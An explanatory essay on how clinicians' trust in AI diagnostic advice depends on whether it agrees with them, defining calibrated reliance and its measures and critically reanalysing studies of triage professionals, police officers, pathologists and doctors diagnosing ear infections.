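# Why clinicians trust AI advice that agrees with them, and what that does to calibrated reliance

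## What it means to trust an AI's advice the right amount

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment suggestion for a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Many current systems use machine learning, applying patterns learned from past cases to new ones. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, place such tools in a wider class where the AI supplies a prediction, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) likens diagnostic software to a second opinion that lets the physician revise a preliminary assessment.

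A dermatologist examines a dark mole and judges it harmless. She runs software on a photograph of the mole, and it also returns "harmless". Reassured, she sends the patient home. In a second version of the case, the patient, the mole and the software's track record are the same, but the software returns "melanoma". She looks again, sees nothing alarming, and concludes that the software has probably misread a shadow. The two versions differ only in whether the advice matched her opinion. Does her trust depend on the software's accuracy or on that match?

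Experimenters have put versions of that question to pathologists, radiologists, dermatologists and intensive-care doctors. Interpreting their answers requires more precise terms, because people use "trusting the AI" to mean different things that don't always occur together.

### Trust is a belief, reliance is an action

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, is the usual starting point for defining trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For a clinician, this means believing that the AI's advice is reliable. Researchers usually measure trust with a rating. For example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a seven-point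 scale with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI."

Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, as seen in the final decision. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. People may therefore follow advice they distrust or reject advice from a source they trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A doctor might likewise doubt an AI's cancer warning but order the biopsy anyway, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Another doctor might think highly of the software but override its advice because she knows something about the patient that isn't in its data.

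A trust rating is weak evidence of how someone uses an AI's advice, and even weaker evidence of whether they use it sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, notes that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A high rating may therefore reflect little more than how often the AI and the user agreed.

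### Calibrated reliance

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can actually do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also require specificity, which matters a good deal in medicine. A doctor whose trust is highly specific adjusts it for each part of a system's job and each situation in which the system works. She might trust a skin classifier on pale skin under good lighting and doubt it elsewhere. A doctor who correctly believes that the software is right 80% of the time has calibrated trust on average, but she can't use that belief alone to identify the 20% of cases it gets wrong.

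Calibrated reliance means acting on AI advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Most authors call this appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives essentially this as a common definition but notes that the literature has not agreed on one. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, also propose a test based on results, in which reliance is appropriate if the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

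Clinicians can't know at the bedside which advice is right, so calibrated reliance is an ideal that researchers can score only afterwards. How close a doctor can get to it depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if the AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than the person using it, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic, so that a person can learn to recognise them.

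The benefit of AI advice also depends on whether the doctor and the AI make mistakes on the same patients. Steyvers and Kumar explain that combining two judges helps most when their predictions are fairly independent. If their errors are strongly correlated, even perfect decisions about when to rely on the AI may not make the pair more accurate than the better of the two alone, because the AI tends to be wrong on the cases where the doctor needs correcting.

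### Four combinations of right and wrong

If the doctor records her judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and the only possible answers are melanoma and harmless, there are four cases, because her judgement and the advice can each be right or wrong. The names for these cases come from *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a thesis on errors in diagnosing ear infections and melanoma. "Confirmation" means the advice matches the doctor's judgement, "conflict" means it doesn't, and "true" or "false" describes whether the advice is correct.

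| Doctor at first | AI's advice | Name of the case | Final decision that is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | True confirmation | The doctor abandons the shared answer |
| Wrong | Right | True conflict | The doctor keeps her first answer |
| Right | Wrong | False conflict | The doctor switches to the AI's answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation | The doctor keeps the shared answer |

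The error in the top row looks odd, since a doctor has to drop a correct answer that the AI has just supported. Rosenbacke's framework concentrates on the other three errors. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to that work, argues for including the top-row error too, along with the four matching cases in which the final decision is correct, because an error count means little without knowing how often the error could have happened. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of software for lung cancer, uses the same eight outcomes.

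The table works only if someone eventually establishes the right answer, and Rosenbacke concedes that medicine often lacks one, for instance when a patient has several interacting diseases. The four rows also leave out cases where the doctor and the AI reach different wrong diagnoses, which can happen when there are three or more candidates.

The doctor can't tell the four cases apart as the researcher can, because she sees only whether the advice matches her own judgment. If she treats every match as reassurance, she is equally reassured by true and false confirmation. If she treats every mismatch as the AI's mistake, she is right in false conflicts but wrong in true ones.

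### Measuring reliance

When the judgement is a number, such as a percentage risk or a drug dose, researchers often use the weight of advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, list it among the standard measures:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the AI gives 40%, and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5, because she moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the advice in full.

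Because the weight of advice formula uses absolute differences, it doesn't show which way a doctor moved. If the AI says 40%, a doctor who drops from 20% to 10% scores 0.5, the same as one who rises from 20% to 30%, so analysts have to check the direction separately. Small disagreements also inflate the result. If the AI says 21% and a doctor moves from 20% to 22%, her weight of advice is 2. When the advice equals the initial judgement, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so it can't show whether a doctor who says 20%, sees 20% and stays at 20% relied heavily on the AI or ignored it.

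Weight of advice also takes no account of whether the advice was any good. For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI's answer / all true-conflict cases

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / all false-conflict cases

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a doctor with perfectly calibrated reliance would score 1 on each. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use relative AI reliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds on both measures. Most of this research was developed outside medicine, though, and 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers.

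An invented example shows how the measures behave. A dermatologist judges 100 moles, first alone and then with the AI's advice.

| Case | Number | Keeps first answer | Changes answer | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| True conflict | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| False conflict | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| False confirmation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The dermatologist alone is right on 70 moles, and the AI alone is right on 80. With the AI's advice, she is right on 75, which is better than her score alone but worse than the AI's. Her relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 0.4, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7.

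She switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong, so her reliance barely tracks the AI's accuracy. The switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer, is 11/30 here and hides this problem because it counts good and bad switches together.

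### What happens to the cases of agreement

Neither relative measure includes the ten false confirmations. If the dermatologist handled every disagreement perfectly, she would score 1 on both measures and still misdiagnose ten patients. Now suppose the 30 conflicts stayed the same, but she and the AI were both right on 40 of the other moles and both wrong on 30. Her relative scores would not change, but her final accuracy would fall from 75% to 55%.

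Schemmer and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the AI's advice matches the person's first answer. If the final answer is also the same, no observer can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. If the final answer is different, they doubt that "reliance" is the right word. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and advice that fails to correct a mistake she would have made anyway.

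Researchers used to count how often people ended up with correct advice and how often they ended up rejecting incorrect advice, whatever they thought at first. This method counts false confirmation as over-reliance, but it makes everyone's reliance look better than it is when agreement is common. The dermatologist ends up with the AI's correct answer in 68 of 80 cases, or 85%, but she had already judged 60 of those 68 moles correctly without help. Excluding those 60 leaves 8 of 20, which is the 40% given by the relative measure.

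Excluding cases where the doctor and the AI agree is therefore reasonable for measuring how people handle disagreement, but it removes the cases in which misplaced trust is hardest to notice. When the AI confirms a wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have been going to give that diagnosis anyway. The advice can still do harm, because a doctor who feels surer may skip the biopsy or the call to a colleague. Detecting this harm requires other data, such as the doctor's confidence before and after the advice or the tests she then orders.

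### Two biases that part ways when the AI disagrees

Two well-known tendencies could keep clinicians' reliance on an AI from matching its accuracy. Automation bias is following a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users who defer to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Confirmation bias is giving more credit to information that supports what one already believes. Health Education England's guidance for health service staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, describes its clinical form as uncritically accepting AI output that agrees with the clinician's intuition. The guidance uses a separate term, rejection bias, for dismissing output that contradicts intuition. The two habits can easily occur together,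 since a doctor who gives extra credit to advice they agree with gives relatively less to advice they disagree with.

When the advice matches the doctor's initial judgement, either bias would lead the doctor to accept it and move on, so cases of agreement cannot show which bias is responsible.

Automation bias and confirmation bias make opposite predictions when the AI disagrees with the doctor. Automation bias predicts that she switches to the AI's diagnosis. Her weight of advice should then be near 1, with high relative AI reliance, low relative self-reliance, and errors concentrated in false conflicts. Confirmation bias predicts that she keeps her own diagnosis. Her weight of advice should then be near 0, with low relative AI reliance, high relative self-reliance, and errors concentrated in true conflicts. In the invented example, a dermatologist with total automation bias would switch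 all 30 times and end with 80 correct diagnoses, the same as the AI. One with total confirmation bias would never switch and would end with 70, the same as she had without the AI. Both would keep their wrong diagnoses in all ten false confirmations.

Real clinicians presumably fall somewhere between always deferring to the AI and always keeping their own answer. The same doctor may defer when she is tired on a night shift and keep her own answer on a case she feels sure about. Health Education England links automation bias to time pressure and low confidence in the task. Keeping one's first answer doesn't prove bias either, because a doctor who is much more accurate than the software should override it most of the time. To show that trust depends on agreement, an experimenter has to record the doctor's judgement before showing the advice, then compare her responses to matching and conflicting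 advice of equal quality.

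## Psychologists and pathologists: two direct tests

Two teams have tested whether clinicians favour AI advice that matches their own opinion. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals receiving triage advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied pathologists estimating how much of a tissue sample is tumour. Both teams found that clinicians accept matching advice more readily, and both attributed this to confirmation bias. The pattern is believable, but the explanation is harder to defend, because clinicians with no such bias would produce much of the same data.

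### Triage advice in mental health care

Triage in mental health care means deciding how urgently a patient needs help and what kind. Bashkirova and Krpan gave short written case descriptions (vignettes) to mental health professionals and to psychology students with a strong grasp of assessment and triage. A mock AI system then gave advice about the patient. Different participants saw different versions, so the study compares groups of people.

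Participants trusted the AI's recommendations more, and were more inclined to accept them, when the recommendations matched their initial diagnosis and professional intuition. According to Rosbach and colleagues' description of the study, participants rated how likely they were to accept the recommendation, and the analysis related that rating to whether the recommendation matched their first decision. The rating measures a stated intention, which is closer to trust than to reliance.

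Participants who rated their expertise higher were more sceptical of advice that disagreed with their judgement. Whether their scepticism was justified depends on how accurate they and the advice were, which self-ratings of expertise don't measure.

Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners do not trust AI unwaveringly or follow it completely. They see this as a benefit because a practitioner who resists can catch a faulty recommendation. They leave open whether an AI with its biases removed could correct the practitioner's own biases. The same resistance could lead practitioners to reject such corrections.

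### The same pattern in police officers

The psychologists' result closely resembles an earlier one from outside medicine. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers on up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total. In each, a suspect was fleeing, and a mock AI recommended one of two places to cut off the escape.

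The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place fitted their professional judgement. In the robbery scenario it was the place near the highway, because officers said that such robbers almost always escape by highway in fast cars. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to see a recommendation for either the expected place or the other one, with or without a short explanation. Participants rated their trust on five items, each from 1 to 7.

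| AI's recommendation | Mean trust without explanation | Mean trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

After adjusting for repeated answers from the same officers, Selten and colleagues estimated that officers trusted expected advice 0.38 points more than unexpected advice, a statistically significant but small difference. All four averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average the officers trusted the unexpected advice too, though somewhat less. The researchers' remark that officers "only trust" confirming recommendations is much stronger than these results support.

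Among officers who saw no explanation, those given expected advice also reported more trust in technology generally than those given unexpected advice (5.60 against 5.03). Among officers who saw an explanation, the two groups reported nearly equal trust in technology, and the gap in their trust in the advice was about half as large. Selten and colleagues thought the imbalance too small to matter and suggested that the advice itself might have caused it.

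Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Trust rose by an estimated 0.13 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. The upper end of that range would be as large as the effect of agreement. The result therefore does not rule out an effect, and Selten and colleagues allow that a small benefit may exist.

The larger difficulty is how "matching" was defined. The study used interviews to decide in advance which place officers would expect, and did not record what each participant would have chosen before seeing the advice. Participants did rate the expected place as closer to their own judgement, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but a difference of that size means many officers must have agreed with the supposedly unexpected advice. This misclassification probably made the measured gap smaller than the true one. But the expected place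 was also the one that experienced officers considered sensible, so an officer who trusts advice to block the highway more than advice to block a side road may simply think it is better advice.

### When advice repeats one's own answer

Selten and colleagues also report that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to go to the recommended place, with each extra point of trust multiplying the odds by about 1.28. They summarise their results by saying that officers "trust and follow" advice that fits their judgement. But an officer who drives to the highway as he already intended counts as having followed a recommendation to go there, even if he never read it.

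Some participants chose between the two places without a recommendation, and their choices would show how often officers pick the expected place unaided. Selten and colleagues left this comparison group out of the analysis because they didn't need it to test any of their hypotheses.

The same problem affects any study that counts acceptance. Suppose a doctor makes yes-or-no diagnoses and ignores the AI entirely. She "accepts" 100% of the advice that matches her diagnosis and 0% of the advice that doesn't. A colleague who gives every recommendation a fair hearing, and switches in half of the disagreements, accepts 100% and 50%. Both accept matching advice far more often than conflicting advice, and neither has done anything in response to a match. As long as people keep an answer that the AI has just supported, which they nearly always do, the arithmetic is simple:

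acceptance when advice matches − acceptance when it conflicts = 1 − switch fraction

The gap therefore only measures how often the doctor keeps her own answer when the AI disagrees. It disappears only if she switches every time, which nobody would recommend. Accepting advice that matches her own answer requires no change of mind, so a high acceptance rate in those cases is not evidence of bias.

Ratings of how likely someone is to accept advice have the same weakness. A psychologist who is sure that a patient needs urgent care will say she is likely to accept the recommendation "urgent", whatever she thinks of the software. Trust ratings are somewhat better, because she can agree with a recommendation and still think the system is unreliable. However, one of the police items was whether the AI "gave a correct recommendation", and anyone who believes her own answer must give a high rating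 to advice that repeats it.

To learn how agreement affects people, a researcher needs to measure a response that can still vary when the person and the AI agree, such as confidence or a numerical estimate. If a pathologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 58%, the two broadly agree, but she still has to decide whether to revise hers and by how much.

### Estimating tumour cells twice

The tumour cell percentage is the share of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Laboratories need it because a genetic test on the sample works only if there is enough tumour DNA. If the pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting cells one by one takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye. They often disagree, partly because the percentage refers to the number of cells, not the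 area they cover, and cells differ greatly in size.

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with such samples: 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of staff. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant first estimated the percentage on 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with the output of a real AI model that detects and classifies cells. The screen showed the model's percentage and two example cells, and participants could switch on coloured dots marking every cell the model had found.

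The team used a working model to see how people react to realistic mistakes. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the images, and the rest included large errors in both directions. For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred after three-quarters of that time. They could still answer after time ran out. After every estimate, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

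The advice helped on the whole. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a short companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

### A slope that any fixed weight produces

To test for confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues looked for cases of false confirmation, following the definition in Rosenbacke's ear infection study. Percentages have no natural line between right and wrong, so the team counted a final estimate as wrong if it missed the true figure by more than five percentage points. Roughly a third of the estimates counted as correct under this cut-off. The team then kept only the cases in which the final estimate was wrong and the pathologist's first estimate,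 the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. That left 216 of the 560 pairs of estimates.

In those cases they compared the distance between the AI's figure and the pathologist's first estimate with the distance between the AI's figure and the final estimate. The two rose together, with a coefficient of 0.61, so every extra 10 points of distance at the start went with about 6 extra points at the end. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people stay closer to advice that was already close to their own view.

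A little algebra shows why that reading doesn't follow. Suppose a pathologist gives the AI's figure the same weight *w* every time, however near or far it is:

final = (1 − w) × initial + w × AI

Subtracting the AI's figure from both sides gives

final − AI = (1 − w) × (initial − AI)

The slope is one minus the weight. A pathologist who ignores the AI has a slope of 1, and one who always copies it has a slope of 0. A slope of 0.61 is exactly what comes from a pathologist who moves 39% of the way towards the AI in every case and has no preference at all for agreeable advice. (Rosbach and colleagues write the starting distance as the AI's figure minus the initial estimate, which would make the slope negative. Their positive coefficient and their explanation of it fit the order used here.)

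The researchers concede that participants who ignored the advice, or gave it a fixed weight, might produce the same outcome. They name commitment bias, a tendency to stand by one's first answer whatever the advice, as one possible cause. Their "might" is too weak, because algebraically any fixed weight below 1 must give a positive slope.

Their supplementary analysis supports the same conclusion. When they divided all 560 cases by the accuracy of the final estimate, the slope was 0.52 for estimates within five points of the truth, 0.64 for moderate errors and 0.49 for severe ones. Because the link also appears when the pathologist's final estimate was accurate, it is unlikely to be specific to false confirmation.

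### Nearby advice against distant advice

The second analysis addresses this weakness, and its logic is sound. If pathologists treat all advice alike, the weights they give their own estimate and the AI's should not change with the distance between the two. If they favour advice that agrees with them, they should give the AI's estimate more weight when it is close to their own.

Rosbach and colleagues kept cases in which both the initial and the final estimate were wrong by more than five points, and split them at the median gap between pathologist and AI, 15 points. They then used regression to estimate how strongly the pathologist's initial estimate and the AI's estimate each influenced the final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, gives the corresponding regression weights for all 560 cases. Standard errors are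 in brackets where the researchers give them.

| | Up to 15 points apart | More than 15 points apart | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 | 560 |
| Weight on own estimate | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.55 |
| Weight on AI's estimate | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) | 0.44 |

When the AI's figure is close to the pathologist's own, it seems to count for more than twice as much as hers, but when the two are far apart, hers counts slightly more. The researchers take this contrast as confirmation that the first result arose because people favour advice that agrees with them.

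The standard errors make that conclusion look premature. The AI's weight differs between the two sets by 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the sets are treated as independent. The weight of the pathologists' own estimates differs by 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.16. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from chance, and Rosbach and colleagues compare the two sets of weights by eye, without reporting a test of the difference.

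The uncertainty is mostly in the nearby cases, and a larger sample would only partly fix it. If a pathologist first says 50, the AI gives 52 and she ends at 51, almost any pair of weights fits. Regression can separate the influence of two figures only when they differ, and the researchers defined this group as the cases where the two figures were close. A chance overestimate of the AI's influence also tends to come with an underestimate of the pathologist's. Rosbach and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that such weights become hard to interpret when the person and the adviser draw on the same information.

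### How the choice of cases could create the result

How the researchers chose the cases is a further problem. They kept a nearby case only if the AI was also wrong by more than five points and all three figures were wrong in the same direction. They put no such condition on the distant cases, where the AI could be wrong in either direction, or right.

If a pathologist's first estimate is wrong and she fully adopts correct advice from the AI, her final estimate is correct. The analysis covers only wrong final estimates, so it excludes this case. The distant set therefore loses cases in which someone gave a lot of weight to good advice that contradicted her. The nearby set can't lose cases this way, because the AI is always wrong there and a pathologist who copies it is wrong too.

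An invented example shows how much this could matter. A pathologist estimates a sample at 50% when the true figure is 30%. She has no preference for advice that agrees with her. The weight she gives the AI's estimate varies between 0 and 1 from case to case, with the same distribution whether that estimate is 40%, which is wrong but closer to hers, or the correct 30%.

| Weight on the AI | Final estimate if AI gives 40 | In the analysis? | Final estimate if AI gives 30 | In the analysis? |
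|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 47.5 | Yes | 45 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 45 | Yes | 40 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 42.5 | Yes | 35 | No |
| 1 | 40 | Yes | 30 | No |

Her average weight is 0.5 in both situations. In the cases that remain after filtering, it is 0.5 for the nearby advice and 0.25 for the distant advice. She would look like a clear case of confirmation bias, but the difference would come entirely from how the researchers selected the cases.

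The real distant set also contained plenty of wrong advice, so the distortion there must be milder than in the example. The same-direction rule for nearby cases adds another distortion, whose direction is hard to predict. Suppose the truth is 40, the pathologist first said 50 and the AI gave 55. If she looks again and settles on 39, she has moved away from the AI and past the truth, so the rule excludes the case, which makes the AI look more influential than it was. If the AI gave 47 and she settles on 39, she has moved towards the AI and beyond it, and excluding that case makes the AI look less influential. Without rerunning the analysis, nobody can say how far these effects cancel. The loss of corrected errors from the distant set, however, predictably favours the hypothesis.

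Rosbach and colleagues offer a second measure of influence that avoids regression. It divides the distance the pathologist moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the AI:

relative reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

Pathologists moved an average of 0.55 of the way toward nearby advice and 0.49 of the way toward distant advice. Ordinary inconsistency could account for this small gap, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same number. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI and happens to change her estimate from 50 to 60. If the AI's estimate was 68, she scores 10/18, or 0.56. If it was 90, she scores 10/40, or 0.25. Random variation can therefore make reliance look greater when the advice is nearby.

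Like the weight of advice, this measure doesn't work when the AI's estimate exactly matches the pathologist's first estimate. If she then changes her answer, the result is always 0.5, regardless of the size or direction of the change. If she doesn't change it, the result is zero divided by zero, so Rosbach and colleagues had to leave such cases out of the 2026 analysis.

### Confidence in shared mistakes

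The confidence ratings avoid most of these difficulties because they don't depend on separating two nearly equal numbers. All of the final estimates in both sets were wrong by more than five points, but the pathologists' mean confidence in them was 3.87 out of 5 in the nearby cases and 3.24 in the distant cases. Pathologists were thus surer of their mistakes when the AI had made a similar one, as one would expect if false confirmation makes people more certain of errors they share with the AI.

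The evidence would be more convincing if the comparison included the pathologists' confidence before they saw the AI's advice, because some images are easier to feel sure about, and a pathologist and an AI may well give similar figures on those. Rosbach and colleagues (2026) collected confidence ratings in both rounds but compared the two sets of images only on the second-round ratings. Mean confidence across all images rose from 3.30 alone to 3.64 with the AI. Knowing how much of that rise came from images where the AI agreed would settle the matter.

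### Time pressure

The researchers concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias became dominant. The slope from their first analysis was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that hurried people fall back on what they already believe.

Since the slope is one minus the weight on the AI, its fall from 0.65 to 0.56 can be explained more simply by a rise in that weight from 0.35 to 0.44, with no change in how people treat advice that agrees with them. Other results from the experiment also show that pathologists relied more on the AI under the countdown. Relative reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant increase, and Rosbach and colleagues found that the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 in the unfiltered data. We can't tell from the slope whether time pressure also made pathologists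 less partial to agreement. The researchers add that a ten-second timer is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Did the pathologists resist contrary advice?

In the companion paper, Rosbach and colleagues describe the pathologists as largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. They base this on how often pathologists revised their first estimate across a clinical threshold to the AI's side. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. Pathologists crossed it in 67 of 560 estimates, moving from the wrong side to the right one 29 times and from the right side to the wrong one 38 times.

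This is compatible with the weight of 0.44 on the AI across all cases, nearly an even split, because a large change in an estimate need not cross the 25% threshold. A pathologist who starts at 60%, sees an AI estimate of 20% and moves 44% of the way ends at about 42%, still well above 25%. By the threshold measure she rejected the advice, even though she moved almost halfway to the AI's estimate. Studies that record only a yes-or-no decision will miss this partial influence.

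The researchers report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful switches as a share of all 560 estimates. But the 560 include every case in which the pathologist and the AI were on the same side of the line, where no such switch was possible. The share of false conflicts that ended in a wrong switch must therefore be higher than 7%.

Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI influenced pathologists less when its advice was poor, though it still had some effect. Reliance was also lower among more experienced pathologists, dropping by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. This fits the scepticism of the self-described experts in the triage study. It leaves the same doubt about whether the scepticism was deserved, because the statistical model relates reliance to experience and confidence but does not include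 accuracy.

### A cleaner test

Some of these problems could be fixed without new data. An analyst could take all 560 pairs of estimates, drop every condition that depends on the final answer, and test whether pathologists moved a larger or smaller share of the way toward the AI's estimate when it was further from their own. The analyst could still sort cases by whether the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's were wrong, because both exist before the pathologist responds to the advice.

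Other fixes need a new experiment, which should include a group that estimates the images a second time without AI. Pathologists' second estimates may move closer to the truth even without advice, and because the AI's estimate is often near the truth, this change would look like the AI's influence. The size of the change in this group would show how much to subtract.

A study should also randomly vary how far the AI's estimate is from the pathologist's, while keeping the advice equally accurate. Suppose the true figure is 40% and a pathologist estimates 50%. The software could randomly show her either 45% or 35%. Both are off by 5 points, but 45% is 5 points from her estimate and 35% is 15 points from it. If pathologists consistently gave more weight to the closer figure, accuracy couldn't explain it. They might still have a defensible reason, because someone who doesn't know the true figure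 can sensibly doubt one that is far from her own.

Such a design would require invented advice, which Rosbach and colleagues deliberately avoided. A real model's mistakes have causes that an experienced pathologist may recognise, such as an unusual stain or a cluster of inflammatory cells. Random offsets lack these clues, so using them would show more clearly how agreement affects trust, but would show less about how well pathologists can spot an AI's errors in practice.

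## Ear infections and melanoma: errors that agreement hides

A yes-or-no diagnosis with a known outcome is either right or wrong, unlike a percentage estimate, so every decision falls into one of the four cases of confirmation and conflict. Rosenbacke had Swedish doctors make such diagnoses in an experiment, then counted the cases in the same way for a much larger German study of melanoma. Rosenbacke concluded that the most insidious errors occur when the AI agrees with a doctor who is wrong. The counts show that such errors are common and that doctors almost never correct them, but the counts are much weaker evidence that the AI's agreement is the cause.

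### Eleven doctors and ten children

Eleven doctors from three Swedish hospitals, nine of them consultants, each judged whether ten young children would develop recurrent middle-ear infections, meaning at least four by the end of a twelve-month study. The children came from an earlier vaccine trial, so Rosenbacke knew which of them had developed recurrent infections. The doctors saw only seven risk factors for each child, such as the number of earlier infections, breastfeeding and family history.

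The doctors first ranked the risk factors by importance and diagnosed all ten children alone. They then saw the AI's yes-or-no answer for each child and could revise their diagnoses. Finally, they saw a chart of how much weight the AI gave each risk factor and could revise again. This produced 110 diagnoses at each step and 330 in all. The doctors thought aloud throughout.

Rosenbacke used an AI that was right about only six of the ten children, so that the doctors would see plenty of wrong advice. The doctors didn't know this and were told to assume that the algorithm had passed validation and met national guidelines.

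Without the AI, the doctors got 55 of 110 diagnoses right, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. They got 58 right when they saw the AI's answer and 63 when they also saw its explanation. Seven of the ten children developed recurrent infections, so the doctors would have got 77 right by answering yes every time. They evidently learned very little from the seven risk factors, and Rosenbacke accepts that they would probably do better in a clinic, where they could examine the child.

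Rosenbacke published every decision, which makes it possible to sort them by the doctor's initial judgement:

| Case | Number | Revised after AI's answer | Revised after explanation | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | 35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True conflict | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| False conflict | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| False confirmation | 24 | 0 | 1 | 23 |

When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, no doctor changed it, and the explanation then prompted one revision in 24. The AI led doctors to correct 18 of their errors, but also to abandon 10 correct diagnoses.

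### Did false confirmation cause two-thirds of the errors?

Rosenbacke reports that false confirmation accounted for over two-thirds of all errors, but the table doesn't support that figure. It shows that the doctors ended with 47 wrong diagnoses, 23 of which (49%) began as false confirmations.

Rosenbacke counts 29 false confirmations in the analysis of the last step, but six of these were false conflicts. In those six, the doctor was right at first, switched to the AI's wrong answer, and then saw an explanation that supported the new answer. Even with the six included, false confirmation accounts for 62% of all errors. Its share passes two-thirds only among errors made when the AI was wrong, where it accounts for 23 of 33.

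The share of errors that are false confirmations is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how doctors handle the other cases. If these doctors had resolved every disagreement with the AI correctly and changed nothing else, they would have made about half as many errors, and nearly all of those would have been false confirmations. A high share can therefore mean that doctors handle disagreement well. The number of false confirmations per hundred patients is more informative, and so is the number that would have turned out differently without the AI.

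### Why nobody changed an answer the AI had confirmed

The doctors' comments show how they regarded agreement with the AI. One, whom Rosenbacke calls Doctor J, said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." But Doctor J could not know which answers were right. J and the AI had initially agreed on five children, and both were wrong about two of them. Doctor E said more cautiously that a hypothesis the AI agrees with "might be more likely to be true".

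Doctor E's reasoning is sound, but Doctor J mistakenly treated the AI's agreement as proof. The doctors were right half the time on their own, and in 35 of 59 cases (59%) when the AI agreed with them. Agreement was therefore weak evidence that they were right, as it should be when the adviser is slightly better than chance.

Both attitudes still lead doctors to keep the diagnoses that the AI agreed with, which was the best policy without some further clue about which ones were wrong. Reversing them all would have corrected 24 errors and spoiled 35 correct answers. Doctor D, the only doctor who reopened agreed cases, used the AI's ranking of risk factors to change two diagnoses, correcting one error and introducing another.

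Rosenbacke attributes the lack of revision to confirmation bias, citing a correlation of 0.91 between the first and last diagnoses in the false confirmation cases. Because the diagnoses were yes-or-no answers, that correlation only restates that 23 of 24 stayed the same and doesn't explain why. Doctors also kept 34 of the 35 diagnoses on which they and the AI were both right, so keeping a diagnosis isn't in itself evidence of bias.

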